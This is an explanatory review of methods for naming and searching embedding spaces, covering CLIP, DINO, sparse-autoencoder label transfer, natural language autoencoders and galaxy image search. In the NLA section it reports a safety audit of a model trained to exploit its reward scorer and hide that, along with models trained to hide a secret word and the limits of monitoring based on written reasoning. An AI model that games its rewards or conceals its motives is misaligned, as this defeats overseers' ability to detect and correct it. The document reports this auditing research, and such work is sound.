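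The measured improvement is small. On 100 photographs, TEXTER's descriptions for the DINO transformer had an average CLIP similarity of 0.233 to the artificial images, against 0.222 for Text-to-Concept and 0.218 for descriptions drawn at random from the same list. The measure also favours TEXTER, because TEXTER itself produces the artificial images. Yamauchi and colleagues used them instead of the original photographs because a description of anything visible in a photograph would score well against it.

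### Borrowing labels for internal features

Language models have a similar problem. They learn from text, but their internal vectors come without labels, and training and labelling a sparse autoencoder for every new model takes a lot of resources. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) reuses the labels from one model to search another.

Their "atlas" is a set of about 16,000 labelled sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma 2, a small Google language model. They ran 500,000 passages of text through both Gemma and the model they wanted to search, and recorded how strongly each passage activated each atlas feature and each unit of the other model. From these activations they computed a map between the two spaces. They got their best results with orthogonal Procrustes, which can rotate or reflect a space but not stretch it.

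A user can then choose an atlas feature, such as one labelled as chess terminology, and see the other model's units ranked by how well they match it. In versions of Meta's Llama model, the top-ranked units for this feature responded to passages about chess moves and chess engines.

Puri and colleagues tested this kind of search in two ways. They first translated 100 randomly chosen atlas features and checked whether the passages that activated a feature in Gemma also ranked highest in the other model. Average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was between 0.36 and 0.49, compared with 0.046 for a random ranking. They then searched for 454 units in Llama whose meanings they had already checked. The mean reciprocal rank, which gives a unit 1 for ranking first and one half for ranking second, was 0.97, compared with 0.015 for a random ranking.

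The second result is less relevant to search by label than it looks, because Puri and colleagues built each query by running example sentences about the concept through Gemma and averaging the atlas activations. The score of 0.97 therefore shows that the two models' spaces correspond closely. The lower precision figures are a better guide to what happens when a user picks a single labelled feature.

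The choice of map had a large effect. Ordinary linear regression, which can stretch the space as Text-to-Concept's map does, scored only 0.03 at locating units. It had done well with 10,000 training passages but got worse with more.

The borrowed directions can also change what a model writes. When Puri and colleagues added them at several layers of Llama, the share of outputs about the chosen concept rose by 85% of the maximum possible increase, compared with under 2% for random directions. All the models in these experiments had learned from text, though, so the results can't show whether labels transfer to a space learned without text.

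*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (Kravets, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering that. The researchers connected frozen vision encoders to a frozen language model through a projector, a linear layer that converts the vector for each image patch into one the language model can process like a word. The language model already had a sparse autoencoder, trained only on text, with labelled features. The researchers trained the projector to help the language model describe images and answer questions about them, and penalized it when the text autoencoder could not accurately rebuild the projected vectors.

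Their three encoders were CLIP and two that learned without captions, DINOv2 and I-JEPA. I-JEPA learns by predicting the embeddings of hidden regions of an image. For DINOv2 with the smallest language model, the penalty roughly tripled how often at least one of the three most active features had a label that another language model judged to fit something visible in the picture.

Kravets and colleagues also checked where the features responded. For labels that named an object, they counted how often the most active patch lay inside the box people had drawn around it. They then changed only the patches containing an object to try to remove or replace it in the language model's description. The judge gave 2 points for a clean change, 1 for a change that added invented details and 0 for a failure.

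| | DINOv2 | I-JEPA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most active patch lies on the object | 92.7% | 70.2% | 20.1% |
| Mean score for removing an object | 1.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Mean score for replacing an object | 1.46 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

DINOv2 scored 35% higher on removal and 47% higher on replacement than the best earlier methods, which edit CLIP's own features. But only 47 of the 100 removals were clean. In one case, removing a cat from a couch led the model to describe a person sitting there.

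Labels from a text model are easier to attach to DINOv2's patches than to CLIP's. Kravets and colleagues attribute the difference to CLIP's training, which rewards a good summary of the whole image but does little to make the network keep local content in the patches where it appears. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of captions, because the encoders also differ in their training data and methods. It also still relies on captions, because the projector learned from 595,000 captioned images and another 665,000 examples of questions, answers and descriptions.

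### Describing an activation in prose

CLIP's phrases and an atlas of features both require somebody to choose or collect the vocabulary in advance. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to write its own descriptions. They applied it to Claude, Anthropic's language model. While Claude processes a text, each layer produces a vector, called an activation, for every token (a word or part of a word). Like an embedding, an activation is a long list of numbers with no stated meaning.

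A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two networks that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one of its prompt tokens and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only this description and uses it to rebuild the activation. The two are trained together. The verbaliser gets a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a closer match, and the reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression on the original activation.

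Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the rebuilt one and $\bar h$ the average of all activations. If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the rebuilt versions have an average squared distance of 0.15 from the originals, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5, or 0.7. A reconstructor that always produced the mean would score 0. The NLAs in the study scored 0.6 to 0.8.

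This measure doesn't require readable text. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled descriptions while their scores kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by training both networks on summaries written by another Claude model, which gave scores of 0.3 to 0.4 before the joint training started. They also checked the finished descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, translating them into French and shuffling their parts. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

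Researchers can also edit descriptions to test whether they are related to the model's behaviour. In one test, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the NLA's description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into vectors and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude's line then often ended in "mouse" or "house", though the intervention succeeded only about half the time.

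The most practical test in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) was an audit of a version of Claude that the researchers' colleagues had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The training produced odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI agent had to find the motive behind them. Without access to the training data that had instilled the motive, agents that could use an NLA succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts. Agents without an NLA succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

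The descriptions contain many errors. One quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that does not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and that claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. They therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and checking important findings by other means. Readers can easily catch false claims about the text by comparing them with it, but they can't check claims about the model's reasoning this way.

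The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during Anthropic's training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), however, reports that in three families of open models, unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour. The paper proposes Flow-NLA, which trains the verbaliser on the whole range of activations compatible with a description instead of on a single rebuilt vector. This prevented most of the growth in unsupported details while keeping the gains in usefulness.

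Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction can succeed even when a description is wrong, because the description only needs to pick out the right activation. If the verbaliser named the same king whenever a text concerned a certain Korean dynasty, the reconstructor could learn to associate that name with the dynasty, whether or not the king appeared in the text. Anthropic's own results give this some support. Deleting true claims harmed reconstruction most, but deleting false claims related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, so some false claims evidently carry useful information.

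Anthropic has nevertheless used NLAs in safety audits of new models before release. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company wants methods that inspect activations directly because newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Monitoring that relies on outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch less.

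The method doesn't carry over directly to DINO. A verbaliser that starts as a copy of Claude can already write, and its internal layers are much like those that produced the activation. A copy of DINO can't produce words, so an NLA for it would need a separate language model and a way to connect the two.

### What the added map brings with it

The main objection to all of these methods is that the translation may import the text model's concepts into a space that isn't organised around them. The experiment by Kravets and colleagues shows that this is a real concern, because adding a penalty to the projector's training roughly tripled the rate of matching labels, even though DINOv2 was frozen and its embeddings didn't change. The rate therefore depends on the projector as well as DINOv2. The encoder still matters, since the same procedure gave very different localisation scores for DINOv2,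 I-JEPA and CLIP.

A linear map can't add information about an image that the embedding lacks. If two images have the same embedding, they also have the same mapped embedding, so they match every phrase equally well. When Text-to-Concept recognises turtles through DINO, DINO's embeddings must therefore contain something that distinguishes turtles from the other animals, and a flat boundary must be enough to separate them.

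But the map can greatly exaggerate a small difference. Suppose a model gives a black cat the embedding (10, 0.1), a white cat (−10, 0.1) and a black dog (10, −0.1), where the first number records colour and the second the kind of animal. The embeddings of the black cat and the black dog are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9998, while those of the two cats point in nearly opposite directions. A map that multiplies the first number by 0.01 and the second by 10 changes the embeddings to (0.1, 1), (−0.1, 1) and (0.1, −1). The two cats then have a similarity of 0.98, and the black cat and the black dog have a similarity of −0.98.

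If CLIP arranges the three pictures in this second way, least squares will find exactly this map. A search for "cat" will then work perfectly, even though the original model sorts animals almost entirely by colour. The search shows that the model records the difference between cats and dogs, but not that the difference is prominent in its space or that the model uses it.

A rotation can't exaggerate in this way, because it leaves every angle and distance unchanged. So the rotation Gupta and colleagues found between separately trained CLIP models is stronger evidence of a shared arrangement than a good affine fit would be. Orthogonal Procrustes has a similar advantage over regression in Atlas-Alignment.

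An affine map can also make parts of a space unreachable by text. ResNet-50's embeddings have 2,048 numbers, while those of the CLIP model that Moayeri and colleagues used have 512. Any linear map from the first space to the second must send at least 1,536 independent directions to zero, so text queries alone cannot detect differences along those directions. The fit is also imperfect in the remaining directions. For many pairs of models, the map explained somewhat more than 60% of the variation in the target embeddings.

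The concepts come from CLIP. CLIP's feature for Brazil, for example, had no equally clean counterpart in DINOv2, but least squares would still approximate CLIP's grouping with the closest combination of DINOv2's numbers. If a search for "Brazil" then returned Brazilian flags and views of Rio, those results would not show that DINOv2 has a feature for Brazil. The method also carries over CLIP's trouble with negation, so Moayeri and colleagues had to search for orange cats that were not indoors by setting a separate threshold for each concept.

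The translation also depends on an existing text model. Moayeri and colleagues could use CLIP because the internet contains hundreds of millions of captioned photographs. For cells or robot movements, someone may first have to pair many examples with descriptions. If text is added later, the original model doesn't need to train on language, but another part of the system still does.

Verbalisers can add far more outside information to their descriptions than linear maps can, because they are complete language models with their own knowledge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a verbaliser's inferences could go beyond what the activation contains, and that the summaries used to start its training introduce unknown biases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites earlier evidence that verbalisers' output often reflects their own knowledge rather than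 the monitored model's.

In the audit, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned about flaws in the scoring system. It could have recalled this knowledge instead of reading it from the activation. The auditor would get the right answer either way, but recall would undermine the claim that the text describes an activation. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's particular biases but not the scoring system behind them, which is some evidence against pure recall.

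Models trained to conceal a secret word provide a cleaner test. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a verbaliser trained only on the original model received activations from three altered versions, each hiding a different word. At positions where all three versions were processing identical text, the verbaliser named the word that version was hiding 12% to 25% of the time. The text and the verbaliser were the same in every case, so the word must have come from the activation.

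## The case that captions hide what they do not mention

Sceptics see a problem in training on captions because it helps determine what the space contains, whereas adding text to a finished space leaves its contents unchanged. The caption "a dog on a beach" omits which way the dog is facing, how many gulls are behind it and whether the picture is in focus. CLIP's loss rewards the image encoder for capturing whatever helps distinguish this caption from the others in the batch, and the omitted details rarely help.

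The formula that Gupta and colleagues derived makes the argument more exact. In a perfectly trained model, the similarity between a picture and a caption depends only on how much more often they occur together than chance predicts. Suppose two photographs differ only in which way the dog faces, and people would write the same captions for both, with the same probabilities. Their embeddings u₁ and u₂ must then be equally similar to every caption embedding v:

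$$(u_1-u_2)\cdot v=0$$

Two different images can have the same similarity score with every caption for two reasons. Their embeddings may be identical, which means the model has dropped the difference between the images. Or their embeddings may differ only in a direction at right angles to every caption's embedding, so the model has kept the difference but comparing the images with captions cannot reveal it.

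A detail that the model keeps but no phrase reaches is a problem for anyone who reads an embedding as a list of words. When SpLiCE rewrites an image embedding a as a weighted sum of phrase vectors, Dc, it leaves a remainder r:

$$a = Dc + r$$

Each weight in c belongs to a phrase, but the remainder r has no phrase attached to it. Suppose the vectors for "dog" and "beach" lie along the first two axes of a three-dimensional space, and the third axis, which no phrase uses, encodes the direction the dog is facing. A photograph at (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) gets a weight of 0.6 for "dog" and 0.48 for "beach" (ignoring the penalty on weights), with a remainder of (0, 0, 0.64). Its mirror image, at (0.6, 0.48, −0.64), gets the same words with the same weights, even though the two embeddings have a cosine similarity of only 0.18.

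### Do captions steer the image encoder?

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, tested this on generated pictures of handwritten digits that varied in colour, size, thickness and other properties. They trained five models, each on captions that always named a different property. In each model, that property gained the most influence over which pictures had similar embeddings. The effect was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder. This makes sense because the image encoder has to produce its vector without access to the caption, so it works best when it emphasises whatever captions usually mention.

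Captions for ordinary photographs usually mention objects, and most of the 98 caption-trained models that Schrodi and colleagues examined placed more weight on objects than on attributes such as colour or material. This bias depends on how likely a caption is to mention a property when the picture has it. Captions for pictures of dogs, for example, nearly always mention the dog but seldom mention that it is wet. Word counts can't explain the bias, because attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large public collection.

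However, models with a stronger bias towards objects were not worse at recognising attributes. Models that were better at recognising objects were generally better at recognising attributes too. Evidently, a property can have little influence on overall similarity and still be easy to find with the right phrase.

Paintings are a harder test, because captions tend to describe what a painting shows, with little about how it was painted. *Does CLIP perceive art the same way we do?* (Asperti, Tonetti and colleagues, 2025) used 1,521 works from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. One of the best CLIP models ranked the right description first for 81% of them, but the right style for only 46%, although there were far fewer styles than descriptions to choose from. Many of the errors were between neighbouring styles, such as Baroque and Rococo. The embeddings probably contain more about style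 than this score suggests, since the probes in *Substance or Style* detected artistic styles in CLIP's space quite well.

Asperti and colleagues also tried to use the embeddings to predict visible defects in AI-generated paintings, such as extra fingers. A linear regression explained almost none of the variation in people's ratings. CLIP may have dropped this information, but with only 953 pictures and several hundred weights to fit, the regression could easily have missed it.

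### The gap between pictures and phrases

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, gave the modality gap its name and measured it as the distance between the centre of the image embeddings and the centre of the text embeddings:

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert=\Big\lVert\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\Big\rVert$$

As in CLIP's loss, the x's are image embeddings and the y's text embeddings. For CLIP the distance was 0.82.

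Part of the gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings exists before training starts. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In one untrained image network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so their embeddings start in different cones.

Training then keeps the cones apart if the temperature is low. When Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other to close the gap, the loss rose at CLIP's final temperature of 0.01 but fell at higher temperatures. They also trained a model that started with almost no gap, and it ended with a gap of 0.75, compared with 1.30 for a model with an ordinary start.

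The gap is one reason why a good match between a picture and a caption may have a similarity of only about 0.3. The average was 0.278 when Asperti and colleagues compared AI-generated paintings with summaries of the prompts behind them. The measurements by Liang and colleagues allow a rough explanation. Two CLIP image embeddings had an average similarity of 0.47 and two text embeddings 0.51, and these averages are also roughly the squared lengths of the two centres. If the centres are 0.82 apart, a picture and an unrelated caption have an average similarity of

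$$\frac{0.47+0.51-0.82^2}{2}\approx 0.15$$

Matching pairs start from this low base, so even if each picture differed from the average picture in exactly the way its caption differed from the average caption, their similarity would average no more than about 0.66. A similarity of 0.28 is only a quarter of the way from 0.15 to 0.66. The estimate is crude because these numbers come from different sets of pictures, but it suggests that the gap accounts for only part of the low similarity, and that most of what distinguishes one picture from another has no counterpart in its caption.

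The gap does little harm when a user ranks pictures by a single phrase, because all the pictures lie on the same side of it. But in a collection that mixes pictures and texts, a typed query tends to return texts before pictures, because two unrelated texts are typically more similar to each other than a picture is to its own caption.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the modality gap. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, attribute it to contrastive training itself, because it persisted when they removed the other suspected causes. Schrodi and colleagues attribute it to what captions omit. In their experiments with digits, a large initial gap closed when the captions named every property of the picture. On real photographs, cutting captions to a half or a quarter of their length widened the gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*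 (2025) lists other possible causes, including insufficient training and the temperature. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as pronounced in models of this type.

Shifting the two regions together after training often makes a model worse, which may be partly because the regions are arranged differently inside. For each class of object, Schrodi and colleagues ranked the other classes by closeness, once using images and once using text, and counted how often the two rankings put a pair of classes in opposite orders. With unrelated rankings, this would happen half the time. For CLIP, it happened 34% of the time for a set of ten classes and about 50% of the time for sets of 100 ImageNet classes. The phrases near "dog" are therefore a poor guide to which pictures are near pictures of dogs.

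### Word order and relations

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested whether vision-language models use word order. Their test, ARO, has more than 50,000 cases. In the relations part, a model had to choose between captions for a photograph, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In the attributes part, the wrong caption might describe an open cat and a crouched door. CLIP scored 63% on relations and 62% on attributes, compared with 50% for guessing. In two further tests, the model had to tell the original caption from four versions with the words rearranged. CLIP scored 46% and 59%, compared with 20% for guessing.

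CLIP's training does little to teach it word order. Even a batch of 32,768 captions rarely contains two with the same words in a different order, so a model can nearly always find the right caption while ignoring the order of its words. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words within captions in standard image-search tests, most models' scores hardly fell.

Fine-tuning CLIP on batches that included captions with swapped words raised its scores to 81% on relations, 71% on attributes, and 86% and 91% on the two word-order tests. Some of this improvement may come from learning to spot odd sentences, which doesn't require the picture. On SugarCrepe, a later test whose wrong captions are fluent and sensible, the same fine-tuning raised the score on swapped words by less, from 62% to 75%.

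Scores like these can't show whether the information is missing from the image embedding or is there but missed when the embedding is compared with text. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) separated the two explanations with generated scenes containing two objects, such as a red cube and a blue sphere. CLIP picked the right caption over one with the colours swapped 58% of the time. But a linear probe on the image embedding identified which of eight colours a given object had 96% of the time, even for combinations of colour and object that were not in its training data.

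The probe can get part of its score without information about which colour belongs to which object. It scored 66% on an encoder trained only to record which colours were present. That still leaves a large difference, and the final experiment confirms that CLIP had kept the information in directions its text embeddings weren't aligned with. Koishigarina and colleagues froze both encoders and multiplied the text embeddings by one learned matrix, which raised the score for matching captions from 58% to 95%. This change made the model slightly worse at classifying single objects.

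### Pairs of pictures that CLIP confuses

CLIP's embeddings represent other details much more weakly. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched two large collections for pairs of pictures with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's space but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. They called these CLIP-blind pairs and wrote questions about the visible differences between the pictures in 150 of them, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

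To test CLIP directly, they grouped the differences into nine kinds and prepared 15 pairs of pictures for each, with a short description of every picture. A model had to match both pictures in a pair to the right descriptions. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. OpenAI's CLIP scored 19%, SigLIP 38%, and the best of the ten models 39%. Larger models trained on more data did better on colour and the state of objects, but no model scored above 27% on the direction things face.

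This search was designed to find only CLIP's failures. A search with the thresholds reversed would presumably find pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates, such as pictures that look alike but contain different writing. Two embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 can also still differ slightly in a way that a probe could detect.

Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, showed that much of the missing detail survives elsewhere in CLIP's image encoder. They compared CLIP with LLaVA-1.5, which gives a language model the vectors that the same frozen encoder produces for all 576 patches of an image. The task was to match two photographs to two captions, such as a mug to the left of a plate and a mug to the right of it. LLaVA got both right in 93.2% of cases and CLIP in 1.9%. CLIP scored far below chance because it usually chose the same caption for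 both photographs, so one answer was right and the other wrong.

A version of LLaVA that received only the encoder's summary vector got 8.7% of the pairs right, while a comparable version with all the patches got 68.9%. So detail is lost largely when the encoder condenses the image into one vector, which is what a search engine stores.

Captions may not be the only cause. Li and colleagues also converted LLaVA into a model that produces one embedding per picture. When the model received a question about position with the picture, it got 95.1% of the pairs right, but without the question it got none. Search engines compute their embeddings before anybody asks a question, so one fixed-length vector has to serve every possible question.

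These scores are all for models from 2021 to 2024. A much stronger text encoder did not help at first. LLM2CLIP, which takes its text encoder from a large language model, got only 1% of the left-right pairs right in 2024. The older scores are a poor guide to SigLIP 2, from 2025, because its mixed training makes it a bigger departure from the earlier models.

Caption-trained models show signs of progress on related tasks. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) fitted linear probes to the patch embeddings of several models. When the probes labelled every region of a scene, SigLIP 2 scored 35.6 out of 100, compared with 25.9 for CLIP and 25.3 for DINOv2. DINOv2 was still the best at estimating depth, with an error of 0.75, compared with 0.82 for SigLIP 2 and 0.88 for CLIP. Newer caption-trained models can evidently keep a lot of local detail in their patch embeddings, but these results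 don't establish that their summary vectors keep it too.

### How much of the picture a feature draws on

Even a correct name can leave out something important about a feature. A feature named "dog" might respond to the whole animal or only to the texture of fur. Ro and colleagues call this difference information scope and measured it for features that sparse autoencoders found in CLIP's patch embeddings.

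The researchers cut two crops from each picture, the second shifted by one patch across and one patch down. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their surroundings and positions in the frame differ slightly. A feature that depends on local content should respond at the same patches in both crops. The researchers measured how far the pattern of activation moved, divided this by the diagonal of the shared area, and averaged the result over the five pictures that activated the feature most.

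In the smallest CLIP model the researchers tested, the shared area is 13 by 13 patches, with a diagonal of about 18.4 patches. If a feature responds at a single patch and that response shifts three patches across and four down, it has moved five patches in a straight line, so its score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. They set the boundary for this model at 0.14, so the feature would count as global. By this standard, 7,247 of the model's 24,576 features were global.

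The two groups of features matter for different tasks. When Ro and colleagues removed the local features, the score for labelling regions fell from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the global ones left it almost unchanged. The division was less clear for classifying whole images, where the highest-resolution CLIP model did slightly better without its local features. The autoencoders also left 10% to 18% of the variation in CLIP's patch embeddings unexplained and therefore unnamed.

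The score measures how stable a feature's position is, so it is only indirect evidence of how much of the picture the feature uses. The same division also appears in DINOv2, SigLIP 2 and a label-supervised model, so it limits what names can convey in any of these spaces and is not evidence against captions in particular.

### Fuller captions and mixed training

If the problem is that captions leave things out, longer captions should help. The experiments with shortened captions support this, as does a small study of hotel rooms. Sultan, Jacobs and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring CLIP for Real World, Text-based Image Retrieval*, described 46 rooms at four levels of detail. On average, the top result's similarity score was highest when the description gave only objects and colours, and lower when it added patterns, materials and positions. They suspect that CLIP's terse training captions are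 the cause. However, they did not check whether the top result was the right room.

This remedy has practical limits. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, so Asperti and colleagues had to shorten the museum's descriptions before using them. Another model can write long captions cheaply, but it will omit whatever it fails to detect, and a search model trained on its captions can reproduce its errors. Schrodi and colleagues could write complete captions only because their digits had a handful of properties, whereas a photograph of a street has too many to list.

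Combining captions with self-supervised training avoids the need to describe everything. Tong and colleagues tried this by mixing DINOv2's features with CLIP's in a model that answers questions about images. Adding the features together made the model better at recognizing visual details but worse at following instructions. Alternating CLIP's patch vectors with DINOv2's improved its recognition of details without making it worse at following instructions. But a detail that enters the space through a self-supervised task doesn't come with a phrase that describes it. In the equation above, mixed training can put more information into a without putting it into Dc, so the nameless remainder may grow.

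A purely self-supervised space has no names, which is the most direct reply to the sceptics. Without a text encoder there is no D, so the whole embedding is remainder. DINO's training also leaves things out, because matching crops of a picture discourages the network from recording anything that changes between them, such as where an object lies in the frame. CLIP's word lists are incomplete, but they are more than DINO offers, as long as the reader doesn't assume that a missing word means the model missed the thing.

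## Can people find things more easily by typing a description?

Somebody looking for a photograph of a dog on a beach rarely cares which way the dog is facing, so the details that captions leave out matter less for search than for understanding an embedding space. Users can also search without typing a description, either by starting from an example and asking for similar items or by browsing a collection arranged so that similar items are close together. Both methods work in a space trained without captions. Most of the evidence on which search method works best comes from benchmarks, and only a few researchers have watched people search.

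### Searching for galaxies

Telescopes have photographed hundreds of millions of galaxies, but hardly any of the pictures have captions. Koblischke, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Search for 100M+ Galaxy Images Using AI-Generated Captions*, built AION-Search to make them searchable. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a low-cost OpenAI model, to describe about 256,000 galaxies chosen at random from the brighter ones. They then used an even smaller model, instructed to avoid words such as "not" and "without", to shorten each description to one sentence. Writing and embedding the captions cost about $150.

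The researchers embedded the images with AION-1, an astronomy model that had learned without captions by filling in hidden parts of more than 200 million observations. They embedded the sentences with an OpenAI text model. They kept both models frozen and trained only two small networks, called projection heads, which convert the image and text embeddings into a shared space of 1,024 dimensions. The training used the same kind of contrastive loss as CLIP. The team can embed new images without captions, and has now embedded more than 100 million galaxies.

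The captions were often wrong. GPT-4.1-mini described 64 galaxies whose features volunteers largely agreed about, and another model extracted answers about those features from the descriptions. Only 50% matched the volunteers' answers. The test was strict, since a description that didn't mention a feature counted as wrong, but the captions are still noisy training data.

Koblischke and colleagues tested searches for three kinds of object: spiral galaxies, mergers (galaxies that are colliding) and gravitational lenses, where a galaxy's gravity bends the light of a more distant object into arcs. They scored the first ten results with normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top of the list. The calculation starts from

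$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{2^{r_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $r_i$ is the relevance of the item in place i, from 0 to 1. For lenses, the relevance is 1 if experts have catalogued the galaxy as a lens and 0 otherwise. For spirals and mergers, it is the share of volunteers who saw that feature. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives the nDCG.

Suppose a collection contains two relevant items, both with a relevance of 1, and a search ranks them first and third. The first adds 1/log₂2 = 1 and the other adds 1/log₂4 = 0.5, for a total of 1.5. The best order would put them first and second, for a total of 1 + 1/log₂3, or about 1.63. The nDCG is 1.5/1.63, or about 0.92.

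Text search beat every image-similarity search in the comparison. For each kind of object, the table shows the best image-similarity search, which always used a version of AION-1, and the search using DINOv2, a model trained on ordinary photographs.

| | Spirals | Mergers | Lenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection | 26% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Text search | 0.941 | 0.554 | 0.173 |
| Best image-similarity search | 0.643 | 0.384 | 0.015 |
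| Image-similarity search with DINOv2 | 0.477 | 0.060 | 0.003 |
| Random order | 0.263 | 0.037 | 0.000 |

The most impressive-looking result, the one for lenses, depends on just two galaxies. The text search had two lenses in its top ten, and its score of 0.173 is what two lenses in fourth and sixth place would give. When the researchers split the collection at random into ten parts and repeated the search in each, the average for lenses fell to 0.058, with a standard deviation of 0.071. The smallest AION-1 model, searching by image, averaged 0.008. The results for spirals and mergers held up much better. Text search scored 0.973 for spirals and 0.456 for mergers, compared with 0.591 and 0.226 for the same AION-1 model.

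The image-search and text-search scores were also calculated differently. Each image-search score is an average over many searches, about 29,000 for spirals and 770 for lenses, each starting from a single example. Each text-search score comes from one phrase per category, such as "visible spiral arms". Koblischke and colleagues note that a different phrase can produce a different ranking, and they leave measuring this effect to later work.

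A single example image also doesn't show which of its properties the user wants. Suppose the first number in an embedding records a galaxy's colour and shape, and the second records arcs of bent light around it. A gravitational lens at (0.95, 0.31) has a similarity of 0.95 with an ordinary galaxy at (1, 0) and −0.81 with another lens at (−0.95, 0.31), so an image search from the first lens ranks the ordinary galaxy above the other lens. If the phrase "gravitational lens" has the vector (0, 1), its similarity is 0.31 with both lenses and 0 with the ordinary galaxy, so a text search ranks both lenses above the ordinary galaxy.

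But a user who already had both lenses could search just as well by averaging their embeddings. The average is (0, 0.31), which points in the same direction as the phrase's embedding. The benchmark compared text search with searches from one example at a time, so its results don't show that a phrase would work better than a few well-chosen examples.

In a separate test with sharper images, Koblischke and colleagues mixed 200 lenses with 20,000 other galaxies. Text search and image search each found 7 lenses in their first 100 results, where a random order would find about one. The text search found 38 in its first 1,000. GPT-4.1, a larger model, then scored each of these 1,000 images five times for signs of lensing. Re-sorting them by average score raised the number of lenses in the first 100 from 7 to 13.

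Adding text does not seem to have changed how much information the embeddings contain about a galaxy's shape. On a test with ten classes of galaxy, a probe (here a small two-layer network) was 84.1% accurate on the text-aligned embeddings and 84.0% on AION-1's original embeddings. This fits the view that text only adds a way to access information already in the embeddings. That access is fairly limited, because assigning each galaxy to the class with the nearest phrase was only 53.3% accurate. Much of the information about these classes can therefore be recovered with labelled examples but not by typing the class names.

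AION-Search also inherited a bias from GPT-4.1-mini, the model that wrote its training captions. Both labelled far too many galaxies as barred spirals, which are spirals with a straight bar of stars across the centre. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1-mini the same request without an image, it wrote descriptions anyway, and 75% of them were of barred spirals. Newer captioning models would presumably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but a user who searches for barred spirals can't tell from the ranking alone how much this bias affected it.

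The researchers also used the tool to look for stellar streams, the faint trails of stars left when a large galaxy pulls a smaller one or a star cluster apart. They typed "galaxy with stream" and found two promising candidates in the first 100 results. They then combined each find with a phrase by adding the two vectors:

$$q = w\,u + (1-w)\,v$$

Here u is the embedding of the galaxy they had found, v is the embedding of the phrase, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user can adjust. They started further searches from each new candidate. One of these searches returned a galaxy with a clear stream as its 159th result.

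Koblischke and colleagues ran dozens of searches, inspected thousands of results and found 36 candidates, none of which matched any of the 12,718 galaxies with known streams or similar features in published catalogues. The typed phrase gave them a starting point they might not otherwise have had. After that, the search relied on examples and on people's ability to recognise a stream. The team did not run the same search without text, so it is hard to say how much the phrase contributed.

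### Searching for cells

People can check a galaxy search by looking at the results, but nobody can recognise a cell's gene-expression profile at a glance, because it is a list of activity levels for about 20,000 genes. Searching by description is therefore more useful for cells than for galaxies, and its mistakes are harder to notice.

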